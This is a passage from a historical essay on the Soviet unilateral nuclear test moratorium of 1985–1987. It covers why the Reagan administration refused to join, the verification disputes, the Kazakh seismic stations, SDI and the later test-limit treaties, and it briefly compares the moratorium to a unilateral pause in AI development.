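# The Soviet Nuclear Test Moratorium of 1985–1987 and the Limits of Unilateral Pauses

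## What the Soviet Union did between August 1985 and February 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev halted all Soviet nuclear explosions on 6 August 1985, a few months after he became leader of the Soviet Union. The moratorium ended with a Soviet test on 26 February 1987. The Soviet government had declared it unilaterally, without a treaty, and could end it at will. Gorbachev invited the United States to stop testing too, but President Ronald Reagan's administration declined and kept testing in Nevada. The episode is a fairly clean case of one rival stopping work on a dangerous technology while the other continued. A company or country that paused advanced AI development alone would be in much the same position.

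### Nuclear testing and its limits before 1985

The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) lists the reasons for American tests: to prove that a weapon works as designed, to advance the design of new ones, to learn what an explosion does to its surroundings, and to check that a weapon is safe. Soviet reasons were similar. The official Russian list, reproduced in the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, has 715 Soviet tests between 1949 and 1990. Of these, 559 had a military purpose, including 445 to develop or improve weapons, 52 to study weapon effects, 36 to study the physics of the explosion and 25 to study safety in an accident. The other 156 were part of a large industrial programme, in which Soviet engineers used nuclear charges to hollow out underground cavities, stimulate oil wells and probe the earth's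 crust.

Of the 715 tests, 453 had yields under 20 kilotons (the Hiroshima bomb released about 15), and the Natural Resources Defense Council infers that many of these tested only the "primary", the first stage of a two-stage weapon. A country that stops testing therefore keeps its existing arsenal and mainly gives up new designs, along with some confidence in modified ones.

The United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing once before, along with Britain, in late 1958. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists no tests in 1959. No treaty required this halt. At the end of December 1959, President Dwight Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume, and promised only to give notice first. France, which had not joined the halt, exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and two more that year. The Soviet Union resumed testing in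 September 1961, although the United States had not yet done so. It conducted 59 tests by the end of the year, including one of about 50 megatons, and the United States conducted ten.

Americans remembered the Soviet return to testing in September 1961 as a trick. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, cites the memoirs of Jack Matlock, a former ambassador to Moscow, who recalled that many of Reagan's officials were determined never to fall for it again. The order of events only partly supports this memory. By September 1961 the United States had been publicly free of any promise not to test for twenty months, and an American ally had been testing for eighteen. But the Soviet Union could not have improvised 59 tests in four months, so its preparations must have been well under way while the halt was still in place.

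The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground ones legal, so the superpowers moved their tests into shafts and tunnels. In 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons. Neither country ratified it until 1990, although the official Russian list shows no Soviet device above that size after October 1975. When Gorbachev took office, both countries could lawfully test underground as often as they liked.

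### The offer and the first term

The first sign of a halt came in a Soviet reply to the Center for Defense Information, a private arms control group in Washington. In 1984 the group had proposed a worldwide test ban to Reagan, and the State Department had turned it down. In January 1985 the group wrote to Konstantin Chernenko, Gorbachev's predecessor, who died in March. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, brought the reply to the group's office in person in April. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests* described two versions of the offer. The Soviet news agency TASS seemed to announce a halt from 6 August whatever the Americans did, while the text Dobrynin delivered made it depend on other nuclear powers' acceptance. Eugene Carroll, a retired admiral at the group, called the wording "troublesome". He had reason to, since an offer that depends on acceptance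 is a proposal for a joint halt and does not commit the Soviet Union to stop testing on its own.

In his first letter to Reagan about a moratorium, dated 10 June 1985, Gorbachev still proposed a joint halt to all nuclear explosions "as soon as possible". In a second letter, on 28 July, he told Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop by itself. He announced the decision publicly the next day, and *Letter dated 30 July 1985 from the Acting Permanent Representative* (Safronchuk, 1985) conveyed his statement to the United Nations. All Soviet nuclear explosions, including industrial ones, would cease on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until 1 January 1986 and would continue after that date if the United States also refrained.

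In the statement, Gorbachev presented the halt as a good example that would help bring about a treaty banning all tests. In an interview with *Time* that September, which Bidgood and Revill quote, he described a broader aim of bringing arms limitation "out of the dead end". Talks on both intermediate-range and strategic missiles had collapsed in late 1983. New negotiations had opened in Geneva in March 1985, the day after Gorbachev took office, but were moving slowly.

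The Soviet Union tested heavily between the two letters. Eight of its ten tests of 1985 took place between 15 June and 25 July, which American officials soon used as an argument. But the official list shows that the Soviet Union had also conducted ten tests by 25 July in 1984. Excluding industrial explosions, the totals by that date were eight in 1985 and seven in 1984. Soviet testers had concentrated their work in six weeks after a quiet spring, and they may well have hurried to finish it before the halt, but the total was ordinary for the time of year.

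### Four extensions and a lapse

The United States kept testing, so under the original terms the Soviet commitment expired on 1 January 1986. That month Gorbachev renewed it for three months, to 31 March, alongside a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000.

The second extension had no end date. In March the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania, known as the Delhi Six, asked Gorbachev to hold off at least until his next meeting with Reagan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Extend A-Test Ban--as Long as U.S. Refrains*, he answered that the Soviet Union would not test after 31 March either, until the United States did. He warned that the halt could not go on "in perpetuity" without an American response. The White House replied that it would need to test in the near future.

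The United States carried out a nuclear test on 10 April 1986, meeting the condition Soviet officials had set for ending their moratorium. The Soviet government responded with a formal statement and claimed its release. The text appears in a volume of translated Soviet reports at DTIC, the Pentagon's technical archive, under a heading that describes the USSR as "free" from the moratorium. A companion volume includes accounts of a deputy minister explaining the Soviet position to six envoys on 11 April and of a Moscow press conference on the American test a few days later. Even so, the Soviet Union continued its halt for almost five weeks without any commitment to do so.

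The explosion of a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station on 26 April revived the promise. On 14 May, in his first public remarks on the disaster, Gorbachev extended the moratorium to 6 August. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet extends test ban. Cites Chernobyl as ominous warning* reported that he also offered to meet Reagan in any willing European capital or in Hiroshima to agree on a complete ban. On 18 August, twelve days after that extension had also expired, he announced on television that the halt would last until 1 January 1987 and proposed that he and Reagan sign a test ban at a summit before the end of the year. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* reported the State Department's reply that a moratorium did not serve the security of the United States or its allies.

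Historians count these steps differently. Bidgood and Revill leave out March 1986 and add a renewal in January 1987. The Soviet Union carried out no tests during this period, even when no promise was in force.

### Unease at home

Most of the August speech was aimed at foreign audiences, but part of it answered Soviet citizens. Gorbachev told viewers that letters from the public carried a "justified note of alarm". He said that the United States had exploded 18 devices in the first year of the halt, three of them unannounced, and that people were asking whether their country was becoming less secure as time passed. He assured them that the leadership had weighed the arguments on both sides and that security was a sacred matter.

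American government analysts thought this unusual in a bulletin of 20 August 1986, now in the Reagan Library's *USSR* file of Gorbachev's speeches. Gorbachev had used a television address to calm the same worry for the second time that year. The day after the address, senior party officials called in the heads of the Soviet media and assigned them propaganda work on the decision. Most of the leaders present dealt with domestic affairs, which suggested to the analysts that the leadership needed to persuade a domestic audience.

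In May the commentator Aleksandr Bovin praised the moratorium on Soviet television but added that he was not sure "our military comrades are happy about it". In June Nikolai Chervov, a general who spoke for the General Staff on arms control, told Budapest radio that a side that keeps testing gains new information while the other falls behind. He said the political benefit still outweighed the military and economic damage. In August Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, told a Prague newspaper that the halt weakened Soviet defence "to a certain extent".

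Chervov's and Zagladin's statements call for some caution, because both men were speaking to foreign media, and officials who wanted the West to take the halt seriously had a motive to stress its disadvantages for the Soviet Union. It is harder to explain the briefing of Soviet editors, or a secret paper from the end of the year, in that way.

### The decision to resume

On 8 December 1986 five senior officials, including the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, and Dobrynin, by then a secretary of the Central Committee, sent the party leadership a plan for ending the moratorium, available in English as the Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986). They wrote that the moratorium had been of great political importance even though the United States had refused to join it. But the Americans had carried out 23 tests in the meantime,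 and abstaining any longer "might cause harm to our security". The officials also mentioned certain political drawbacks without specifying them. They concluded that testing had to resume.

The rest of the paper deals with how to resume testing without spoiling the good impression the moratorium had made abroad. To avoid the appearance of a burst of testing, the officials wanted the number of tests in 1987 to stay roughly at the level before the moratorium. They advised the government to declare that it would test only after the first American explosion of 1987, that it would return to the moratorium at any time if the United States stopped testing, and that it was ready to negotiate a ban at once, in stages if necessary. The stated purpose was to put more pressure on Washington. The officials proposed broadcasting the news on 11 or 18 December, both Thursdays, because Western media covered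 world events most fully at the end of the week.

The paper is better evidence of what people responsible for Soviet defence believed in private than of why Gorbachev began the moratorium. They believed that the halt put the Soviet Union at a growing military disadvantage unless the United States also stopped testing, and they treated it as something that could not last. The paper does not prove that the moratorium was propaganda from the start. The signatories were explaining how to end the policy sixteen months after Gorbachev had begun it, so they had every reason to list its political gains, and they do not discuss his reasons for beginning it.

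Events followed the plan closely. The Soviet Union did not resume testing on 1 January 1987. The United States tested in February, and on 26 February Soviet scientists set off a device of under 20 kilotons in a tunnel at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan. The official list classes it as a physics experiment. The first test for weapon development came on 12 March.

We can tell whether the Soviet Union also kept to the planned level only if we separate weapon tests from industrial explosions, which took place away from the test sites. The table separates them, using the official list for the Soviet figures. The American figures come from the Arms Control Association and leave out one or two joint tests with Britain each year.

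| Year | Soviet tests at weapon test sites | Soviet industrial explosions elsewhere | Soviet total | American tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 16 | 11 | 27 | 18 |
| 1985 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 17 |
| 1986 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| 1987 | 17 | 6 | 23 | 14 |

Some catalogues give 24 Soviet tests for 1987, apparently because they add an entry for 17 April that has no yield and no number in the official list. The official list shows no tests for 1986, but Russia does not count most experiments that release the energy of about a ton of TNT or less, so the list could omit very small ones conducted during the halt.

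The moratorium cut testing short in 1985, so 1984, the last full year of testing, is a better baseline for 1987. By that measure, the plan held. The Soviet Union carried out 17 explosions at the weapon sites in 1987, compared with 16 in 1984, and the total yield of all its explosions was about 1,190 kilotons, compared with 1,320. The pace was somewhat faster than in 1984, because the 17 explosions took place within ten months. At the 1984 rate, the weapon programme would have carried out about 25 tests during the halt, and it did not try to make them up in 1987.

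## Why the United States refused to join

The Reagan administration had already opposed a complete test ban for three years when Gorbachev's letter arrived. In August 1982 Reagan had signed a directive, NSDD 51, which called nuclear testing "indispensable to a credible nuclear deterrent" and ruled out talks on a complete ban for the time being. Its text is in a folder of White House papers at the Reagan Library, *CHRON August 1985 (4)*, along with memos that officials wrote in the two weeks after the Soviet announcement. Once the Soviets announced the moratorium, officials had to explain their opposition to a ban.

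### Deterrence and the need to test

Reagan restated the policy on 23 December 1985 in the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 203* (1985), writing that "we will have to conduct nuclear tests" as long as the United States and its allies depended on nuclear weapons for their security. The White House had said on 19 December that tests kept the deterrent credible and the arsenal reliable and safe (Reagan Library, 1985). The administration still described a complete ban as a long-term objective, but said it would first require deep cuts in nuclear arms, much better verification, a better balance of conventional forces, and less reliance on nuclear deterrence.

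The condition about conventional forces reflected NATO's reliance on nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet armies. *Why the U.S. Must Test Nuclear Weapons*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, argued that Moscow wanted to weaken the American deterrent so that Soviet conventional forces could dominate Europe, the Middle East and East Asia. On this view, an equal halt would hurt the United States more because it relied more on nuclear weapons. In his 1982 directive, Reagan also warned that a ban could favour the Soviet Union "even assuming Soviet compliance", but did not explain how.

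In a letter to Reagan dated 12 September 1985, in the Reagan Library's *1985 Correspondence*, Gorbachev accepted that both he and Reagan understood how much nuclear explosions mattered for keeping existing weapons effective and developing new ones. He saw this as the reason to stop testing. He argued that both arsenals were so large that a mutual halt would not hurt either country's security.

In *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*, the historian David Holloway published four internal Soviet papers written before Gorbachev and Reagan met in Iceland in October 1986. According to the longest, a background paper, the Soviet Union could keep its strategic forces at their current effectiveness for five to ten years after a complete test ban by building warheads of types it had already tested. But Soviet officials also thought that calculations and modelling could not guarantee that the warheads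 would work.

If American warheads aged at a similar rate, a joint halt of five months, or even nineteen, would have carried little risk. A permanent ban carried more, though the United States later took that risk too. According to *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025), the Clinton administration decided in the 1990s that it needed no further tests for safety or reliability. Reagan's argument was therefore weak against the temporary halt Gorbachev proposed. It also applied to any ban, however well verified, so the Soviet Union could not answer it by offering inspections.

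### The timing of the two weapons programmes

Reagan's most specific complaint was about timing. In August 1985 he told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests; they don't have any more to do", and that a mutual halt would prevent the United States from catching up. According to a news report reprinted by Sikh Heritage Education, he said the Soviet Union had finished testing for the SS-18, a heavy missile he compared to the American MX, while the United States still had to test for Midgetman, a small missile meant to match the newer Soviet SS-24 and SS-25. NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet* reported that he would join a permanent ban once the United States had matched Moscow militarily. His staff quickly said he was not proposing anything new.

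There was some truth in this. Bidgood and Revill describe an American modernisation programme that Reagan began in 1981, which included a revived bomber, the MX missile and nuclear cruise missiles for submarines. The Soviet programme had begun in the late 1970s and slowed by 1985. They cite Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, who found that the Soviet Union started only one new strategic missile programme in the 1980s. A halt in 1985 therefore came at a more convenient time for Soviet weapon designers than for American ones.

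But the Soviet Union had not finished testing. The one new programme Podvig identifies was the R-36M2, a new version of the SS-18, which Reagan had offered as an example of completed work. In the Reykjavik background paper, officials wrote that a ban would complicate the development of warheads for new land-based, sea-based and air-launched missiles. They also considered testing "on a speeded-up schedule" if the moratorium ended, to make up for lost time. The Soviet Union returned to a normal pace of weapon testing in 1987, which is also hard to explain if its programme had nothing left to do. Reagan's own staff made a narrower claim in a draft reply to Gorbachev in August 1985, saying that the Soviet Union had apparently completed its essential testing "for 1985".

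The United States was probably not behind, either. The Soviet officials judged the two countries' strategic forces to be technically equal and thought that a joint ban would preserve this parity. They even worried that a very low limit on the size of tests would favour the United States, which had better computers and laboratories. They were writing in secret for their own leaders and had no obvious reason to overstate American strength. A joint halt would have delayed more American than Soviet projects, but would not have locked the United States into an inferior position.

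### Verification and the offer of inspectors

In its December statement, the White House cited the Soviet return to testing in 1961 as proof that moratoria were unreliable. The administration had also accused the Soviet Union of violating the Limited Test Ban Treaty and of probably exceeding the 150-kiloton limit of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Together, these charges implied that the Soviet Union might test secretly during a halt, or prepare quietly and then resume openly, as it had in 1961. Inspectors and seismometers help detect secret tests but offer much less protection against an open resumption. The best protection against that is to keep one's own test site and laboratories ready.

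To address the danger of secret tests, Gorbachev wrote to Reagan on 5 December 1985 that the Soviet Union would accept inspections if the United States joined the halt. This was a large change from 1963, when, as von Hippel and colleagues point out, the treaty left underground tests legal because the Soviet Union rejected the American demand for up to five inspections a year. TIME called Gorbachev's offer deliberately vague but reported that it had persuaded Reagan to discuss verification. In mid-December, 46 senators, including twelve Republicans, urged Reagan to resume talks on a test ban.

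The administration accepted inspection in principle but would not stop testing in exchange for it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites*, Reagan's spokesman, Larry Speakes, said that verification should not be linked to an end to testing. In his directive of 23 December, Reagan authorised American experts to discuss both sides' proposals, but their objective was agreement on verifying the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and a companion treaty on industrial explosions, not a joint halt to testing.

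As a counter-offer, Reagan invited Soviet experts in July 1985 to measure the yield of an American test in Nevada with any instruments they liked. He attached no conditions and hoped for a similar invitation in return. Measuring yields would help enforce a 150-kiloton limit, but verifying a complete ban would require detecting any explosion at all. Gorbachev replied in September that continued testing "in the presence of somebody's observers" would be the same arms race.

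The two governments also disagreed about how to measure the yield of a test. The Americans favoured CORRTEX, which tracks the shock wave through the rock within a few tens of metres of the explosion. Thomas Cochran (1987) explained in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that CORRTEX worked well between 75 and 150 kilotons but less well for smaller tests. It also relied on the country conducting the test to supply accurate information about the rock and the placing of the device, and without that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or more. Soviet officials therefore thought it a poor way to detect cheating.

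### The seismic stations in Kazakhstan

Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was by then running a project that tested Soviet willingness to allow foreign monitoring. In October 1985 Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that foreigners could set up seismometers around the main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk. Cochran presented a plan at a meeting in Moscow in May 1986, and the NRDC and the Academy signed an agreement within days. Some members of the Politburo, the party's top leadership, strongly opposed it, but the first station began work on 9 July. By the end of August there were three, each about 200 kilometres from the test site.

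The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) predicted that the finished stations would detect explosions at the site as small as a few tons. That sensitivity depended on instruments in boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, away from noise at the surface. The teams began to install them only in early 1987, at about the time the moratorium ended. During the moratorium, the scientists relied on simpler surface instruments, which covered only its last seven and a half months, from July 1986. The stations could therefore provide good evidence that Semipalatinsk was quiet in that period, but for the previous eleven months the United States had to rely on more distant instruments, though *TIME* reported that seismic devices outside the Soviet Union could detect most underground nuclear explosions.

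Three stations around one site could not monitor a whole country. Cochran cited an estimate by the seismologists Evernden, Archambeau and Cranswick that 40 stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a ban on tests above one kiloton. They allowed for explosions muffled by being set off in a large underground cavity, which Soviet engineers knew how to make. Archambeau was the project's technical adviser, so the estimate came from a supporter of the ban, but even it left explosions below one kiloton in doubt.

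On 1 August 1986, instruments picked up a disturbance near the other Soviet test site, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, where earthquakes are rare. Peter Smith reported in *Geosciences* that seismologists could not identify it from data recorded in the region, but that recordings from farther away later showed it was an earthquake. A government under pressure to respond to a suspected violation might not have waited for that finding.

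The Kazakh stations also helped with the older dispute over the 150-kiloton limit. Seismic waves lose less energy in the upper mantle beneath the Kazakh test site than beneath Nevada, so a Soviet explosion produces a stronger signal at distant stations than an American one of the same yield. American officials had not corrected enough for this difference, so they had overestimated the yields of Soviet tests. Scientists could measure the difference by recording American tests at the Kazakh stations. Cochran said in April 1987 that the first results were consistent with Soviet compliance, and that the evidence for violations had "evaporated" as seismologists improved their estimates.

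Both governments limited what the scientists could do. Once Soviet testing resumed, the Soviet government insisted that the stations shut down around each test. The teams had trouble getting back to restart them, so the stations were off about half the time. The Soviet government could have imposed such limits earlier, since the agreement was private and bound neither government. The Reagan administration refused to let Soviet seismologists visit the planned stations in Nevada unless they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX. The seismologists instead met in California and chose the Nevada sites from slides, rock samples and maps.

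Gregory van der Vink and Paine, who studied the talks on the two unratified treaties, later accused test-ban opponents of exaggerating the uncertainties of seismic monitoring to protect testing. The visa dispute fits that charge, though the doubts about monitoring very small tests were real.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

Some of Reagan's officials suspected that the halt was aimed at the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles. One proposed SDI weapon would turn part of the energy of a nuclear explosion into a beam of X-rays to destroy missiles in flight. Developing it required nuclear tests. On 28 December 1985, five days after Reagan signed his directive, the United States set off a device in Nevada, code-named Goldstone, as part of this work.

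The Soviet papers for Reykjavik support the suspicion, at least for 1986. Officials wrote in the background paper that a complete ban or a joint moratorium would "completely" exclude full-scale development of such weapons in both countries. They believed that the United States had refused to stop testing mainly because it wanted to finish this research. Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, put it more bluntly before the summit: "if there are no tests, there will be no SDI."

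Chernyaev was exaggerating, since a test ban would have ended one branch of SDI but left most of the programme intact. Gerold Yonas, a former chief scientist of the SDI organisation, said in a talk printed alongside Cochran's that the greatest progress had been in interceptors that destroy a target by colliding with it, which needed no nuclear explosion.

The Soviet Union would also have given something up. It had carried out five tests for X-ray lasers since 1980 and postponed three more because of the moratorium. The officials thought that a complete ban would harm Soviet defensive weapons more than any other part of the arsenal. They were writing more than a year after Gorbachev began the moratorium, so the papers do not establish why he began it, but they do show that the Soviet aim the Americans objected to was real. Reagan, who according to Bidgood and Revill had decided by September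 1985 not to trade SDI away, considered that aim reason enough to refuse.

### A private letter and a public announcement

Gorbachev announced the halt only a day after writing to Reagan about it. Jack Matlock, who then handled Soviet affairs on Reagan's staff, later called this "typical Soviet procedure when no agreement is expected". In a reply drafted in August, Reagan's staff complained that the way Gorbachev announced the halt suited "propaganda use" better than serious negotiation. The complaint had some merit, although Gorbachev had privately proposed a joint halt seven weeks earlier without success.

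The Americans handled their own offer in much the same way. *Draft Presidential Letter to Gorbachev* (Matlock, 1985) shows that officials were already preparing the Nevada invitation on 18 July, so they did not invent it in answer to the moratorium. But when Gorbachev's letter came, they hurried to publish the invitation so they could, in one official's words, "announce it as a counter to the Soviet ploy". Speakes read it to reporters shortly before Gorbachev's announcement. TASS dismissed it as a distraction from American reluctance to limit testing.

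The August draft reply proposed that each leader name a representative for confidential talks, but Reagan's staff also saw a public advantage in the offer. In a covering memo for Reagan, they pointed out that if Gorbachev refused, "our public posture will subsequently be strengthened". The file does not show that Reagan sent the letter.

Governments often seek credit for offers they sincerely mean, so the publicity is weak evidence of whether either offer was sincere. What each government had to give up is better evidence. The moratorium delayed Soviet weapons work, while the Nevada invitation let American testing continue as planned.

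### What negotiation could have settled

Several of the American objections left room for compromise. The Soviet background paper included the option of delaying a ban for one or two years to allow more testing. Another option was a yearly quota, with ten tests as an acceptable number: two of 150 kilotons, four of 50 and four of less than 20. Either arrangement would have given American designers time to finish some of their work. But these were internal ideas from 1986, and Gorbachev was asking for a complete halt.

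Some American officials were also ready to go further than Reagan's directive. In August 1985 the State Department drafted a letter for Secretary of State George Shultz to send to his Soviet counterpart. It proposed that experts from each side visit the other's test sites. If their work succeeded, the administration would ask the Senate to approve the two unratified treaties, and the governments would then negotiate a limit below 150 kilotons. The Soviet specialists favoured a limit somewhere between 10 and 50 kilotons. A limit of 20 to 30 kilotons might have suited Reagan, since they thought it would prevent the Soviet Union from developing new strategic warheads to counter SDI but still allow most of the nuclear devices meant for missile defence.

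Inspectors and more seismic stations could have made a limit of this kind verifiable, and private talks would have dealt with the complaint about propaganda. But Reagan believed that the United States had to test as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, and he would not give up SDI. *TIME* reported that he was not eager for a total ban even if the two sides could solve verification. Patient negotiation might have produced lower limits on testing in 1985 or 1986, but probably not the joint halt that Gorbachev wanted.

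## What the moratorium changed, and the test limits that followed

Gorbachev never got the joint halt he asked for. The two governments agreed on no new limit during the moratorium, and the Soviet Union eventually resumed testing. The moratorium can be judged a failure on those grounds, but Bidgood and Revill argue that it revived discussion of test limits, and so helped prepare the way for a joint experiment in measuring explosions in 1988 and for ratification of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1990. Their argument is consistent with the earlier failures, but it relies on a chain of causes, and some of the links are much weaker than others.

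### Osgood's strategy

Scholars who see a delayed effect often rely on GRIT, or graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, a strategy that the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in 1962. Osgood saw the arms race as a spiral in which each side's threats provoked the other's. He wanted one side to reverse it by taking conciliatory steps without first negotiating a bargain. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, reprinted his six rules:

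1. The risk of each step should depend on how far the opponent has reciprocated.
2. Steps should vary in kind and place, and include cultural, economic and political ones as well as disarmament.
3. The opponent should not be able to predict a step before its announcement.
4. The steps must reflect a sincere wish to reduce tension.
5. The initiator must announce them publicly in advance, as part of a deliberate policy, and invite the opponent to reciprocate in some form.
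6. The initiator must keep them up for a considerable time, whether or not the opponent reciprocates at once.

The first rule protects the initiator by having it begin with steps that would do it little harm if the other side ignored them. The last is meant to reduce suspicion over time, since a government has little reason to keep up a trick for long when doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

Osgood's supporters pointed to June 1963, when President John F. Kennedy announced in a speech that the United States would stop testing in the atmosphere. Within days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty followed that summer. But Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later recalled that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Bundy also said he had not heard of GRIT until long afterwards.

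Gorbachev's moratorium fits some of the GRIT rules well. He announced it in advance, invited the United States to join and kept it up for almost nineteen months. But a complete halt was a large first step, and its size did not change with American behaviour. Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff report in *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying* that the political scientist Alexander George also thought it too conditional for GRIT. The public announcement required by the fifth rule also helped convince Reagan's staff that the offer was propaganda.

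In a 1998 article, Alan Collins applied GRIT to Gorbachev's foreign policy. He argued that the Soviet Union began to reduce Western distrust by continuing the moratorium even though the United States refused to join. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman had already described Soviet policy as a "super-version" of GRIT in 1990. In their simulations of great-power relations, a form of GRIT with steadily growing cooperation worked best. They concluded that the moratorium had improved the Soviet Union's image among the American public, American allies and a few of Reagan's officials.

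A better image does not amount to reciprocation. Schneider and colleagues also called Goldstein and Freeman's account of individual Soviet initiatives "somewhat impressionistic". In *Reply*, his response to a critic, Collins (1999) conceded that Gorbachev's use of the strategy was perhaps unconscious. He added that the Reagan administration seemed intent on accepting Soviet concessions without reciprocating, and attributed them to its own toughness. If he is right, the concessions may have encouraged some American officials to hold out for more, the opposite of what Osgood intended.

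Schneider and colleagues tried to test the effect statistically. They took reported US–Soviet events from a database covering 1948 to 1989, scored each as cooperative or hostile, and calculated Soviet net cooperation towards the United States for each month. The figure rose abruptly by about 35 points when Gorbachev took office and seldom fell below zero afterwards. The months in which he announced major unilateral steps, including the moratorium and its extensions, had no significant effect of their own.

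This is weaker evidence against GRIT than it seems. The statistical test measured Soviet behavior, whereas Osgood's theory predicts a change in the opponent's behavior. It also looked for a jump in the month of each announcement, so it could easily miss a slow change in American attitudes. More important for the moratorium, the model worked almost as well when the change began in December 1984, so relations may have been improving eight months before the halt.

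### Congress and the vote of August 1986

Von Hippel (2019), in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*, wrote that the moratorium substantially affected Western public opinion. Votes in Congress are firmer evidence than his account, because he was a committed opponent of testing and had taken part in the contacts that led to the seismic stations in Kazakhstan.

In early 1986 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 148 for a non-binding resolution urging Reagan to resume talks on a complete ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The House : Test-Ban Treaty*. The Senate had passed a similar measure two years before, so some of this support predated the moratorium. On 8 August the House went much further, voting 234 to 155 for an amendment to the defence bill that would stop American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union also refrained and accepted monitoring. Voteview's *Key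 Vote 99th Congress > House > Vote 726* (1986) gives the length of the halt as one year, and the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Test Ban* as nine months.

The Soviet Union had already stopped testing, so the amendment would in effect have forced Reagan to join the moratorium. He attacked the amendment in a radio address on 16 August, threatening to veto the bill and reminding listeners that the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961 (Reagan Library, 1986).

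The House gave way on 10 October, the day before Reagan and Gorbachev began their talks in Reykjavik. The Speaker, Thomas O'Neill, explained that Congress "cannot sit at the bargaining table in Iceland", according to a White House news summary in the Reagan Library. Norman Dicks, a Democratic congressman, said his colleagues did not want Reagan to be able to blame them if the summit failed.

In return, Reagan promised to ask the Senate early in 1987 to approve the 1974 treaty and its companion treaty on industrial explosions. He made the promise in a statement the same day, also held by the Reagan Library. If the Soviet Union had not accepted better verification by then, he would still ask, but with a reservation that kept the treaties from taking effect until it did. Once both treaties were ratified, he would propose talks on further limits, leading eventually to an end to testing. His spokesman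 admitted that this did not substantially change American policy, but Reagan had now committed himself to a timetable. The *New York Times* attributed the new approach to bargaining with the House.

This is the moratorium's best-documented effect on American policy, and it is modest. The House majority for a conditional ban outlasted the moratorium. In May 1987, after Soviet testing had resumed, members voted for the ban again, 234 to 187, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Backs Ban on Anti-Satellite Tests*. Congress dropped it that autumn in another compromise with the administration, and the House passed it again in 1988, 214 to 186.

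The share of members voting in favour fell each time, from 60 per cent in 1986 to 56 per cent and then about 54 per cent. The idea kept majority support but lost ground after the Soviet moratorium ended.

### From expert meetings to a ratified treaty

American and Soviet experts on testing met six times in Geneva between July 1986 and July 1987. In September 1987 the governments agreed to open full negotiations that December and to proceed in stages. Each side visited the other's test site in January 1988. Later that year they carried out the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each country's scientists measured the yield of a nuclear explosion at the other's site. Both governments ratified the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1990, and it came into force that December.

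The first meetings took place during the moratorium, which is some evidence that it helped start them. But the talks followed an American agenda. At the United Nations in September 1984, almost a year before the Soviet halt, Reagan had proposed exchanging visits to test sites, and the Joint Verification Experiment was close to what he had suggested. By the eve of the Reykjavik summit, American officials thought Gorbachev was ready to drop his demand for an immediate end to testing and to negotiate about monitoring. The talks went ahead after he had dropped that demand and the Soviet Union had resumed testing.

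The moratorium may have made it harder for Reagan to refuse to talk, and so brought the negotiations forward, but it probably had little influence on their result. The treaty only confirmed the 1974 limit, and no lower limit followed.

### The thaw and other explanations

The improvement in US-Soviet relations would account for much of this even without the moratorium. Relations began to improve in late 1984, when Reagan met the Soviet foreign minister, and this led to the Geneva arms talks. Progress on testing after 1986 came alongside progress on missiles, where the two governments had stronger reasons to agree.

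Scholars also disagree about what caused the thaw. Some, such as Condoleezza Rice, argued that American pressure left Gorbachev few choices. Schneider and colleagues found that Soviet behaviour followed American behaviour more closely under Reagan than under earlier presidents, but could not show that pressure had made the Soviet Union more cooperative. Jason Ralph objected in *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999) that the conflict was about more than the military balance. Suri (2024), in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, gave weight to both the leaders and economic and social change. On any of these accounts, the moratorium was one conciliatory step among many, and its effect is hard to isolate.

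The peace movement campaigned for a test ban before, during and after the moratorium. The movement and the moratorium probably reinforced each other. Campaigners could point to a Soviet government that had stopped testing, and Gorbachev had an audience in the West because campaigners had already made testing a public issue.

Protest in Kazakhstan had a more direct effect on Soviet testing. In February 1989 radioactive gas escaped from an underground test at Semipalatinsk, and public anger forced the site to close. The Soviet Union moved its testing to Novaya Zemlya, where it met international protests and carried out only one more test, on 24 October 1990. Local opposition had already done much to stop the programme by the time Gorbachev declared a second moratorium.

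### The halts of 1991 and 1992

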